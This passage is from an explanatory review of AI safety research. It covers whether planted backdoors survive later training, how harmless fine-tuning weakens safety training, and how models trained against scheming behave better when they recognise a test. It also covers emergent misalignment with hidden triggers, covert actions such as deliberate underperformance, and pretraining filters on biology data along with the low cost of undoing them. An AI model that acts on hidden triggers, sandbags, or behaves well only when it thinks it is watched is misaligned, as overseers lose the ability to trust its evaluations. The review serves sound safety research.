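Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, found a similar result with a different flaw. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in a prompt and to deny doing so. It obeyed about 81% of the time. After further training on just 500 examples of generic, harmless instructions and answers, it obeyed 8% of the time. The model might have lost its ability to decode the instructions, so they also tested a model trained never to say the word "smile". After training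 on 4,000 generic examples, it said the word in 175 of 200 replies to prompts that invited it.

This fragility can make a safety method look better than it is. Basani and colleagues took the model that obeyed hidden instructions and trained it to be honest about its mistakes. Its rate of confession, which was meant to be a proxy for honesty, rose from 0.6% to 58.5%. But the trained model obeyed the hidden instructions only 8% of the time, so most of its confessions were to something it hadn't done. It also confessed after 28% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

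Several things seem to affect whether a planted behaviour survives later training. The behaviours that disappeared easily often came from fewer examples, or from LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. In the Llama replication, more planting generally made the behaviour last longer. The strength of the later training also matters, since pirate training needed less than a tenth as many steps when its learning rate was tripled. Another factor seems to be whether the later training changes the model's answers to all prompts, including those with the trigger, as pirate training does. These factors don't reliably predict the outcome, since the 8-billion-parameter model that resisted everything had received the least planting of the five.

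### The wrapper hypothesis

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, proposed a reason why behaviour that training seems to have removed often returns. They argue that if a model already has an ability f that is useful for a new task, fine-tuning usually leaves f in place and adds a small transformation g on top of it, which they call a wrapper, so that the model outputs g(f(x)).

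The researchers tested this on models small enough to examine in detail. In some, they wrote the ability directly into the weights with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a network. Others learned their abilities from strings of letters generated by a formal grammar. In one experiment, a model first learned mainly to count how often the letter a appears in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b always appeared exactly once more than a. The model could get every training example right by counting a and adding one, so here g(n) = n + 1.

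The evidence suggests that the fine-tuned model used the fixed difference as a shortcut and largely kept its underlying ability to count a's. It failed on strings without the fixed difference. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from its activations, and removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count them. These results were clearest at low learning rates. Fine-tuning changed the underlying computation more when the learning rate was higher and the data contained no shortcut.

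Jain and colleagues also tested how quickly models relearned the original task. A model regained its old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps if that ability was properly suited to the new task. When the model had relied on a shortcut, as in the counting example, relearning took about 3,000 steps, modestly fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model that had started by learning to count b.

Another test used short children's stories, which are closer to ordinary language. The researchers trained models to write stories with features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then retrained them to write twists again. A control model had never seen a story with a twist. The fairest comparison uses the treatment that reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same level as the control. After 300 steps of retraining, 69% or 81% of the treated models' stories had a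 twist, depending on the learning rate used earlier, compared with 44% of the control's. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the researchers may have judged very few stories at a time, and the exact sizes of the gaps mean little.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for something similar in a model that had undergone a common form of safety training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

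Loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N).

P is the probability of the preferred text divided by its probability under the original model, and N is the same ratio for the rejected text. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how much weight the difference gets.

The researchers applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019, to make it less toxic. An automatic toxicity rating of its replies to provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights in every part of the network pointed in almost the same direction as before, including the value vectors that make insults and obscenities more likely. Small changes throughout the earlier layers had shifted the model's internal signals so that they activated those vectors less strongly. When the researchers made just seven of the vectors easier to activate, the toxicity rating rose back to 0.458. In the two-weight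 example, training likewise changed retrieval and left the stored number almost intact.

Unlike the wrappers in the counting models, this change was spread across many layers. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the training objective explains the difference, since preference training discourages large departures from the original model and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. "Wrapper" describes well how such training affects behaviour, but a developer shouldn't expect to find the wrapper in a separate layer.

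### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens safety training

Safety training is a form of fine-tuning. If it too only suppresses abilities without removing them, later training for an unrelated purpose might undo it.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat with one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers, then gave the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5. The share given the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, had a somewhat smaller effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

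Mixing in examples of refusals helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca with 250 of them added gave the worst kind of reply to 21.8% of the harmful requests, and with 1,000 added the figure was 22.1%. A safety check after fine-tuning could also miss deliberate tampering. When the researchers planted a trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo using 200 examples, half of them refusals, the model gave the worst kind of reply to only 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, but to 63.3% with it.

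The effect still exists in newer models, though ordinary data now seems to do less harm. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found that commonly used harmless datasets weakened safety relatively little. Automatic moderation tools flagged examples in some of these datasets, so part of the effect in earlier studies may have come from text that wasn't entirely harmless.

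But some harmless data did serious damage. Wang and colleagues compared two sets of harmless requests, of which the original model had mistakenly refused 91% and 94%. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, with the same harmless answers as targets. One copy then failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests, and the other failed to refuse only 5%. The researchers think the second copy had learned a narrow exception based on a superficial feature of the requests, while the first had learned to refuse less in general. They trained only one model for each condition, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. A developer therefore can't judge the risk just by checking whether the training data is harmful.

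*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that take in sound. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, or only a small part of the weights. Either would fit the wrapper hypothesis. Deliberate tampering is easier. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can undo the existing protections for open-weight models.

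Generic instruction data erased a planted bad behaviour in Basani's experiments and weakened good behaviour in Qi's. Such training doesn't seem to affect harmful and safe tendencies differently in this respect. A behaviour that later training doesn't exercise, such as a sleeper agent's, may fade or survive depending on how firmly earlier training established it, so there is little reason to be confident of either outcome.

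### When the model recognises the test

So far, researchers have chosen the trigger. A more troubling possibility is that a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues.

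Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while pretending to cooperate. It is hard to observe directly, so the researchers measured covert actions as a proxy, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written principles and has it reason about them before acting. The principles prohibited deceiving people or acting covertly.

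The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training therefore carried over to new situations more than it would have if the models had learned only a narrow exception.

But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers altered this reasoning to see whether such remarks affected the models' behaviour. When the models had reason to think they were in a test, they took fewer covert actions, and when the researchers removed such remarks, the models took more. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from the models recognising tests better. The researchers don't claim to know how large that part is.

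Test recognition alone could explain the fall in o3's rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4% only if o3 recognised about 97% of the tests. This rough estimate assumes that o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test and still did so 13% of the time when it didn't, which gives an overall rate of 13% × 0.03, or about 0.4%. If it recognised far fewer, the training must also have changed how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test. Counting remarks in its reasoning gives only a lower limit on how many tests it recognised, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

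In terms of the earlier formula, the trigger for bad behaviour would now be the absence of any sign of a test. Developers can't reproduce that trigger just by adding more test prompts. They would need either tests so realistic that the model couldn't tell them from actual use, or evidence from something other than behaviour in tests.

### Planted and unplanted behaviour

The main objection to model organisms is that their harmful behaviour was planted and didn't arise by itself. Hubinger's models were trained on many examples that paired a fixed cue with a fixed response. Deception that developed in ordinary training might be more durable, because many parts of training would have reinforced it and it would have become mixed up with useful abilities. It might also be less durable, because nobody would have trained it in deliberately, and the same safety training might have prevented it from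 forming at all.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that their experiments don't show how likely a model is to become deceptive. They argue that if one did, standard safety training might fail to remove the deception and could create a false impression of safety. Some planted behaviours disappear easily, which doesn't refute the claim that training can fail but does make the original result a weaker guide to how often it would. The pirate experiments arguably support the claim, and a commenter on *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* questioned whether pirate training had removed anything, given that the behaviour returned.

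The objection also applies to the methods researchers use to look inside models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found these methods easily identify hidden behaviours in model organisms, most of them made by fine-tuning a finished model. The paper's own experiments show that how easy a behaviour is to interpret depends strongly on how it was trained in. A method that finds a planted flaw may therefore work less well on a flaw that arose in another way.

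Some evidence comes from misbehaviour that lies between the two cases. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, although nothing in the training data had taught them to. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove it.

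One remedy is to mix the bad data with ordinary helpful conversations. Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and such conversations, then asked them standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The researchers then asked the models to format their answers as Python code, which made the answers resemble the insecure code in the training data. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the share of misaligned answers was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

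The researchers had chosen the insecure code, but training produced the wider misbehaviour and its trigger, neither of which they had planted. In another experiment, they mixed poisonous recipes for fish dishes with safe recipes for other food. A version of GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

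Further safety training didn't solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The resulting models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts resembled code. The remedies made misbehaviour less frequent even with such prompts, so they were worth applying, but they helped much less than the standard tests alone would suggest.

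## Leaving dangerous biology out of a language model's training text

Later training rarely removes everything a model has learned about a subject. Pretraining filtering avoids this problem by leaving chosen text out of the data before training begins. Unlearning often interferes with a model's ability to retrieve what it knows, whereas filtering affects only what it learns, so a filtered model that fails a biology test probably doesn't know the answers.

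*Deep Ignorance* provides the strongest evidence that filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. They used the same model size and training settings throughout, so they could attribute any differences between the models to the filter.

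### A keyword list followed by a classifier

The main pretraining data contained about 410 million documents, and checking them all with a large language model would have taken far too much compute. The researchers therefore filtered first with a keyword list. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as related to dangerous biology, and kept 6,178 terms that were fairly specific to those papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks.

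The second stage is a classifier, a much smaller language model that estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. It runs only on the documents that the keyword list flagged. For example, the list may flag a health leaflet that mentions pathogens only to tell people to cover their coughs, and the classifier should let it through.

In a test on scientific papers and web pages, O'Brien and colleagues found that the keyword list alone flagged 98% of the unwanted documents, but about 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. They also set a low threshold for the classifier, removing any document with a passage that it rated more than about 1% likely to be unwanted. Building the filter and applying both stages to all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

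The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific text and more questions with answers. The "strong filter" used only the keyword list on both parts of the data, and removed 8.4% of documents from the main part and 9.4% from the last part. The "weak filter" filtered the main part the same way but also used the classifier on the last part, and removed 5.0% of documents there. Models trained on filtered data went through some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

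This filter also depends on a proxy, because both stages learned what to filter from the WMDP papers, and the test questions come from the same collection. A low WMDP score is therefore good evidence that the filter removed what WMDP covers, but weaker evidence that it removed other dangerous knowledge.

### Correcting the test

Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right without knowing any biology. To find questions with such shortcuts, the researchers showed three language models the four answers without the question. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right this way and kept the other 868.

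They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the four options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, corrected it for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. The table shows the scores before anyone tampered with the models. Random guessing would score about 25% in every column.

| Model | Multiple choice without the 405 questions | Answers rated separately | MMLU (general knowledge) |
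|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the model rated each answer separately, the strong filter left no sign of the dangerous knowledge. The filter was less effective on the multiple-choice test, where the filtered models kept 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from shortcuts remaining in the questions, since the researchers dropped a question only if all three models guessed its answer. General biology that the filter rightly left in may also contribute.

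The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions on biology. To check, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources. Both improved by only about two percentage points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

Filtering hardly reduced the models' general knowledge, although the strong filter removed nearly a tenth of the documents. But these models are weak, so the results may not carry over to much more capable ones. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the full set of biology questions, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model of similar size.

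### Circuit breaking

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier work had found to be the most tamper-resistant of the methods that treat a finished model. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes text on the forbidden subject. If h₀ is the original model's activation for a token and h is the treated model's, training on forbidden text pushes

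cos(h, h₀) = (h · h₀) ÷ (‖h‖ × ‖h₀‖)

towards zero. A value of 1 means that the two activations point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. A second term keeps h close to h₀ on harmless text. Unlike RMU, circuit breaking has no single target for all hazardous text.

In this study, circuit breaking trained only the LoRA weights added at six layers, leaving the original weights and any knowledge in them unchanged. The researchers also tested a version that disturbs the model's activations during training to bring out forbidden answers, and trains the model to withhold them despite the disturbance.

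Before tampering, neither approach had a clear advantage. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions and held up better when the prompt included sixteen questions with their answers. Filtering gave lower scores when the model rated each answer separately, and did better on average when a program searched for a string of characters that would draw out correct answers. A developer who saw only these results would have little reason to pay for a new pretraining run.

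### What fine-tuning brought back

The difference appeared in the adversarial test, when the researchers fine-tuned each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of WMDP's biology papers. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long.

They also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to imitate a user with no interest in dangerous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. This test is more informative about what the weights contained than fine-tuning on biology papers, because general encyclopedia articles could hardly have taught the answers to specialised virology questions. The model with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along.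 The filtered models' progress on the biology papers showed that they could still learn, so damage to the models doesn't explain why WikiText didn't raise their scores.

Accounts differ on how much knowledge had returned by the end of the adversarial test. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in a blog post that all the models improved but that the filtered ones remained "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered baseline. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment as needing up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance, which suggests complete recovery. Both accounts could be right if the filtered models reached the unfiltered model's original score but not the higher score it had after the same fine-tuning. Otherwise, the blog post is the better guide, because O'Brien and colleagues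 ran the experiment.

305 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the text the models had trained on. The researchers call the filter resistant to tampering rather than robust, and they don't expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data.

Adjusting the models' internal signals directly was a more successful form of tampering, and it raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. The same method failed when the models rated each answer separately, so the researchers suspect that the gain came from a general trick for multiple-choice tests.

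### Supplying the information in the prompt

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training text if that information is in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of WMDP's biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

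A low score can also mislead because a user with the right paper can supply the facts the model lacks. The remaining gap suggests that background knowledge still helps a little even when the model is given the answer.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the supplied abstracts, because scrambling a model's internal signals also prevents it from using what it reads. The combination also resisted prompts with solved examples better than filtering alone. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts.

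O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model the right paper, or a search tool that finds it, can also read the paper without the model, so the model adds less to what that person could already do. This is a fair point about looking things up, but a capable model can also explain a paper and combine it with others, and a test with one abstract per question doesn't measure either ability. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for the weakness in closed models, where a company could keep sensitive papers in a database and let its model consult them only for trusted scientists.

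The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models falsehoods. Claude rewrote the WMDP papers twice, once with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and once with so many misplaced ideas from school biology that the text was close to nonsense. The researchers added these documents to the last part of pretraining. The false documents slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests they raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them.

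False text shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that it instead made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit the remaining shortcuts in the test. Because they rewrote each paper separately, the errors didn't form a consistent false account. Slocum and colleagues had more success implanting false facts with documents that all described the same imagined world.

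### What it costs to undo the filter

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues reported roughly 17 hours of fine-tuning on two H200 chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take to be the total for four runs. One run would then need close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be $170. The lower figure is probably right, because a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations for one run, which would take a single chip about nine hours at 40% of its top speed.

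O'Brien and colleagues don't dispute that the computing is cheap. They say that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could almost certainly continue for thousands more. They argue that getting good training text is harder, and cite the cost of making WMDP.

| | Maiwald and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | Computing for one fine-tuning run | Collecting suitable text, with expert help |
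| Estimate | About $50, and under $100 | Possibly tens of thousands of dollars; WMDP cost over $200,000 |
| What they assume | The attacker already has the text and the skill | The attacker has to assemble the text |

The two estimates are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about which cost would stop an attacker. The $200,000 overstates the cost of the text, because it also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. But WMDP is a deliberately harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which may be harder to find and recognise. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results of training on it.

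The blog post reports that the filtered models stayed behind after 10,000 steps, so it is also unclear whether $50 is enough for a full reversal. The filter seems most useful against people who lack the text or the expertise, and it offers much less protection against a well-resourced group that has both.

### The objection that models will do their own research

In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an early and encouraging study by Yanda Chen and colleagues. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites it alongside *Deep Ignorance* as showing that good filters strongly suppress knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

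The best-known objection to filtering also comes from Anthropic. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse there, wrote on X that the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do. Removing enough to make them unhelpful for weapons work would probably have taken out a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. Wei expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check what users ask and what the model replies.

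Wei gave no figures. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that outsiders couldn't judge the claim without knowing how careful the filter was, which tests Anthropic had used, and whether it had replaced the removed text with harmless biology. Replacing the text this way had prevented most of the side effects in the researcher's own experiments. The researcher suggested that a company could give most users a filtered model and give registered scientists a second copy trained on the removed text.

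The results with supplied abstracts support Wei's point about tools, which will matter more as models get better at finding and using information. How much it matters also depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs a closed model can check the model's searches and replies, and if those checks work well, filtering adds less. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the checks out, so the model's lack of knowledge is one of the few protections left.

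### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Wei's other point, that effective filtering would remove too much useful knowledge, depends on how precise a filter can be. If a filter can only keep or remove whole documents, it must either discard the useful text around a dangerous paragraph or let the paragraph through. Even short passages can teach a model what the filter was meant to exclude. OpenAI removed French documents from GPT-2's training data, but the model still learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

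Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the model's knowledge of related biology. In one version, the model could read medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced those tokens with a meaningless placeholder.

They labelled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" could count as medical. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset.

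In models of 521 million parameters, token filtering could make predictions of medical text just as bad as document filtering did, with less harm to predictions of biology. Rathi and Radford then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

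For the largest models, the slowdown was a factor of about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with placeholders. It grew with model size, which is encouraging if the worry is that larger models will work out what the filter removed. The 7,000 figure is probably less exact than it looks. If computation grows with the square of model size, as it roughly does under the paper's training plan, the smallest model used about 1/870 as much computation as the largest. The figure then relies on extending the curve for unfiltered models to sizes well below the smallest one trained.

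The advantage was smaller when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers. To match the unfiltered model, a model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, while a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering did much better in *Deep Ignorance*. The filters may explain part of the difference, because Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against false alarms, whereas O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms to miss very little. The two studies also used different subjects and unlearning methods.

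A developer may also want a model that lacks knowledge of a subject to decline questions about it instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it did not refuse other questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

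The researchers think the task is easy after token filtering because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make them treat two removed subjects differently.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

All these filters need labels, and the model still learns from any unwanted text they miss. SGTM, the method from *Beyond Data Filtering*, handles missing labels better. It reserves some attention heads and some of the units in each MLP for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as unwanted can change only these reserved weights. The reserved weights are switched off on text labelled as safe, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to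 zero.

Unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes the reserved weights too, probably because they already handle that subject best. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, SGTM therefore removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish was unlabelled. Less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. On Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

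A developer who wants several versions of a model can use a related method. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small separate module to each layer for each sensitive subject. Deleting a subject's modules removes most of what the model learned about it, and the developer can keep them in versions for trusted customers. In their main experiment, they trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced five versions, which performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered text, at a fifth of the training cost.

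The compute ratio is the share of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict the text as well as the tested model did. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and lower ratios on the unwanted subjects are better. When half the training data had no labels, the modular model scored 0.60 on those subjects and filtering scored 0.85. The modules helped, but 0.60 is still far from showing no knowledge of the subjects. Part of that score reflects general language skills, which help a model predict text on any subject.

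Roland and colleagues also trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both filtering and the modules removed more of the unwanted subjects in larger models. But their relearning test was mild, using about half a million tokens for each subject, roughly 600 times fewer than the test in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect that more data would bring back some of the lost ability, even in filtered models. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the model.

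## Leaving viruses out of protein models

Developers of AI models for biology also filter pretraining data, and it is easier for them to choose what to remove. Public databases usually record which organism a protein or genome comes from, so developers can leave out viral entries without guessing what each one would teach the model. Developers who filter web pages have to judge whether a page about hygiene, for example, contains dangerous knowledge.

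### What these models learn, and why developers leave out viruses

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. A protein language model treats the chain as text and is trained to predict hidden amino acids from the rest. Evolution has mostly kept chains that work, so a model that predicts well has learned something about which combinations work. Biohub, which released the newest models in the ESM family of protein models in 2026, calls this the family's core hypothesis. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, works similarly on DNA, predicting the next letter of a genome.

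Such a model can estimate the effect of a mutation without any further training:

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid).

A very negative score means the change is implausible under the model, which suggests that it would damage the protein. These scores help researchers find mutations that cause disease and design new drugs, but they could also help someone modify a virus.

Evo 2's developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data because of ethical and safety risks, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as wanting an open model that "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". EvolutionaryScale removed virus data from the training set of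 its open ESM3 model, along with some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins. The safety worry became more concrete in August 2026, when The New York Times reported that Arc Institute scientists had used AI to create new kinds of viruses.

The filter also disadvantages legitimate users. Black and colleagues note that weaker models of viruses could slow vaccine design, a delay that would matter most in a pandemic.

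### Training the same model with and without viruses

Evo 2's poor scores on human viruses don't show how much the filter removed, because nobody outside Arc Institute has an unfiltered version to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere, solved this problem by training both filtered and unfiltered models themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, a predecessor of ESM3, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

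They defined six sets of proteins to exclude, each contained in the one before:

- all viral proteins, plus similar proteins from other organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus)
- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viral pathogens of particular concern
- proteins from influenza A

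They trained filtered models with each of the first four exclusions, except at 3 billion parameters, where they used only the first two. They used the last two sets only to sort the test proteins into groups.

The researchers then tested each model on three tasks. First, the model predicted hidden amino acids in proteins that weren't in its training data. Second, it ranked mutations by their likely effect, and the researchers compared this ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Third, a simple classifier used the model's attention to predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

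The table shows what changed on viral proteins when the researchers left out all viral proteins.

| Parameters | Increase in loss per hidden amino acid | Change in correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

For mutations, only the changes at the two largest model sizes are statistically significant. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size, and the correlation by less than 0.009. In the folding task, the largest model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others.

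The gap grows with size because models trained on data that includes viruses improve faster on viral proteins as they get larger. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For non-viral mutations, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

At 650 million parameters, broad filtering also had hardly any effect on the loss on non-viral proteins. The widest exclusion removed 42 times as many entries as excluding human viruses alone, and raised the loss on viral proteins about 1.6 times as much. Jerry Wei's objection that an effective filter would remove too much useful biology therefore seems weaker for these models than for language models, except when the users are virologists.

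However, the averages are a poor guide to any particular virus. For the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.342 on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 on the family that includes influenza. Retroviruses also accounted for over three quarters of the increase in loss. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so the filter had more to remove there. At 650 million parameters, the pathogens of particular concern accounted for about 5% of the increase in loss. A developer who reported only the average for all viruses could mislead readers about how much the filter affects the most worrying ones.

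### What it costs to restore the lost ability

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, until each matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The next table shows how much computation this took for models trained with the widest exclusion. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The dollar figures assume $4 per hour for an H100 chip.

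| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Predicting effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 0.15 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | under 0.15 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs ($13–15) | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs ($2–4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs ($16–23) |

The most expensive case cost less than $80 and took, by a rough estimate, less than half a percent of the computation used to pretrain the model.

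The recovery seems genuine. When the researchers gave the restored and unfiltered models the same further training on mutation measurements, their average correlations on viral proteins ended within 0.001 of each other. But the restored models still scored up to 0.136 lower than the unfiltered model on some individual viral tests, and they became slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

The researchers had expected larger models to need less data to recover, because larger models usually learn more from each example. The larger models improved more per step of fine-tuning, but they had more to regain. For example, a model that gains 3 points per step needs five steps to regain 15 points, while one that gains 2 points per step needs three steps to regain 6. Each step also takes more compute in a larger model, because every token passes through more weights.

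The evidence that larger models need more data is less complete than the evidence that they need more computation. Dividing the computation by model size suggests that the 650-million-parameter model needed two to four times as much data as the 150-million one. The ranges for the two largest models overlap, partly because the researchers tested the largest at only four points during fine-tuning. They also trained just one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes.

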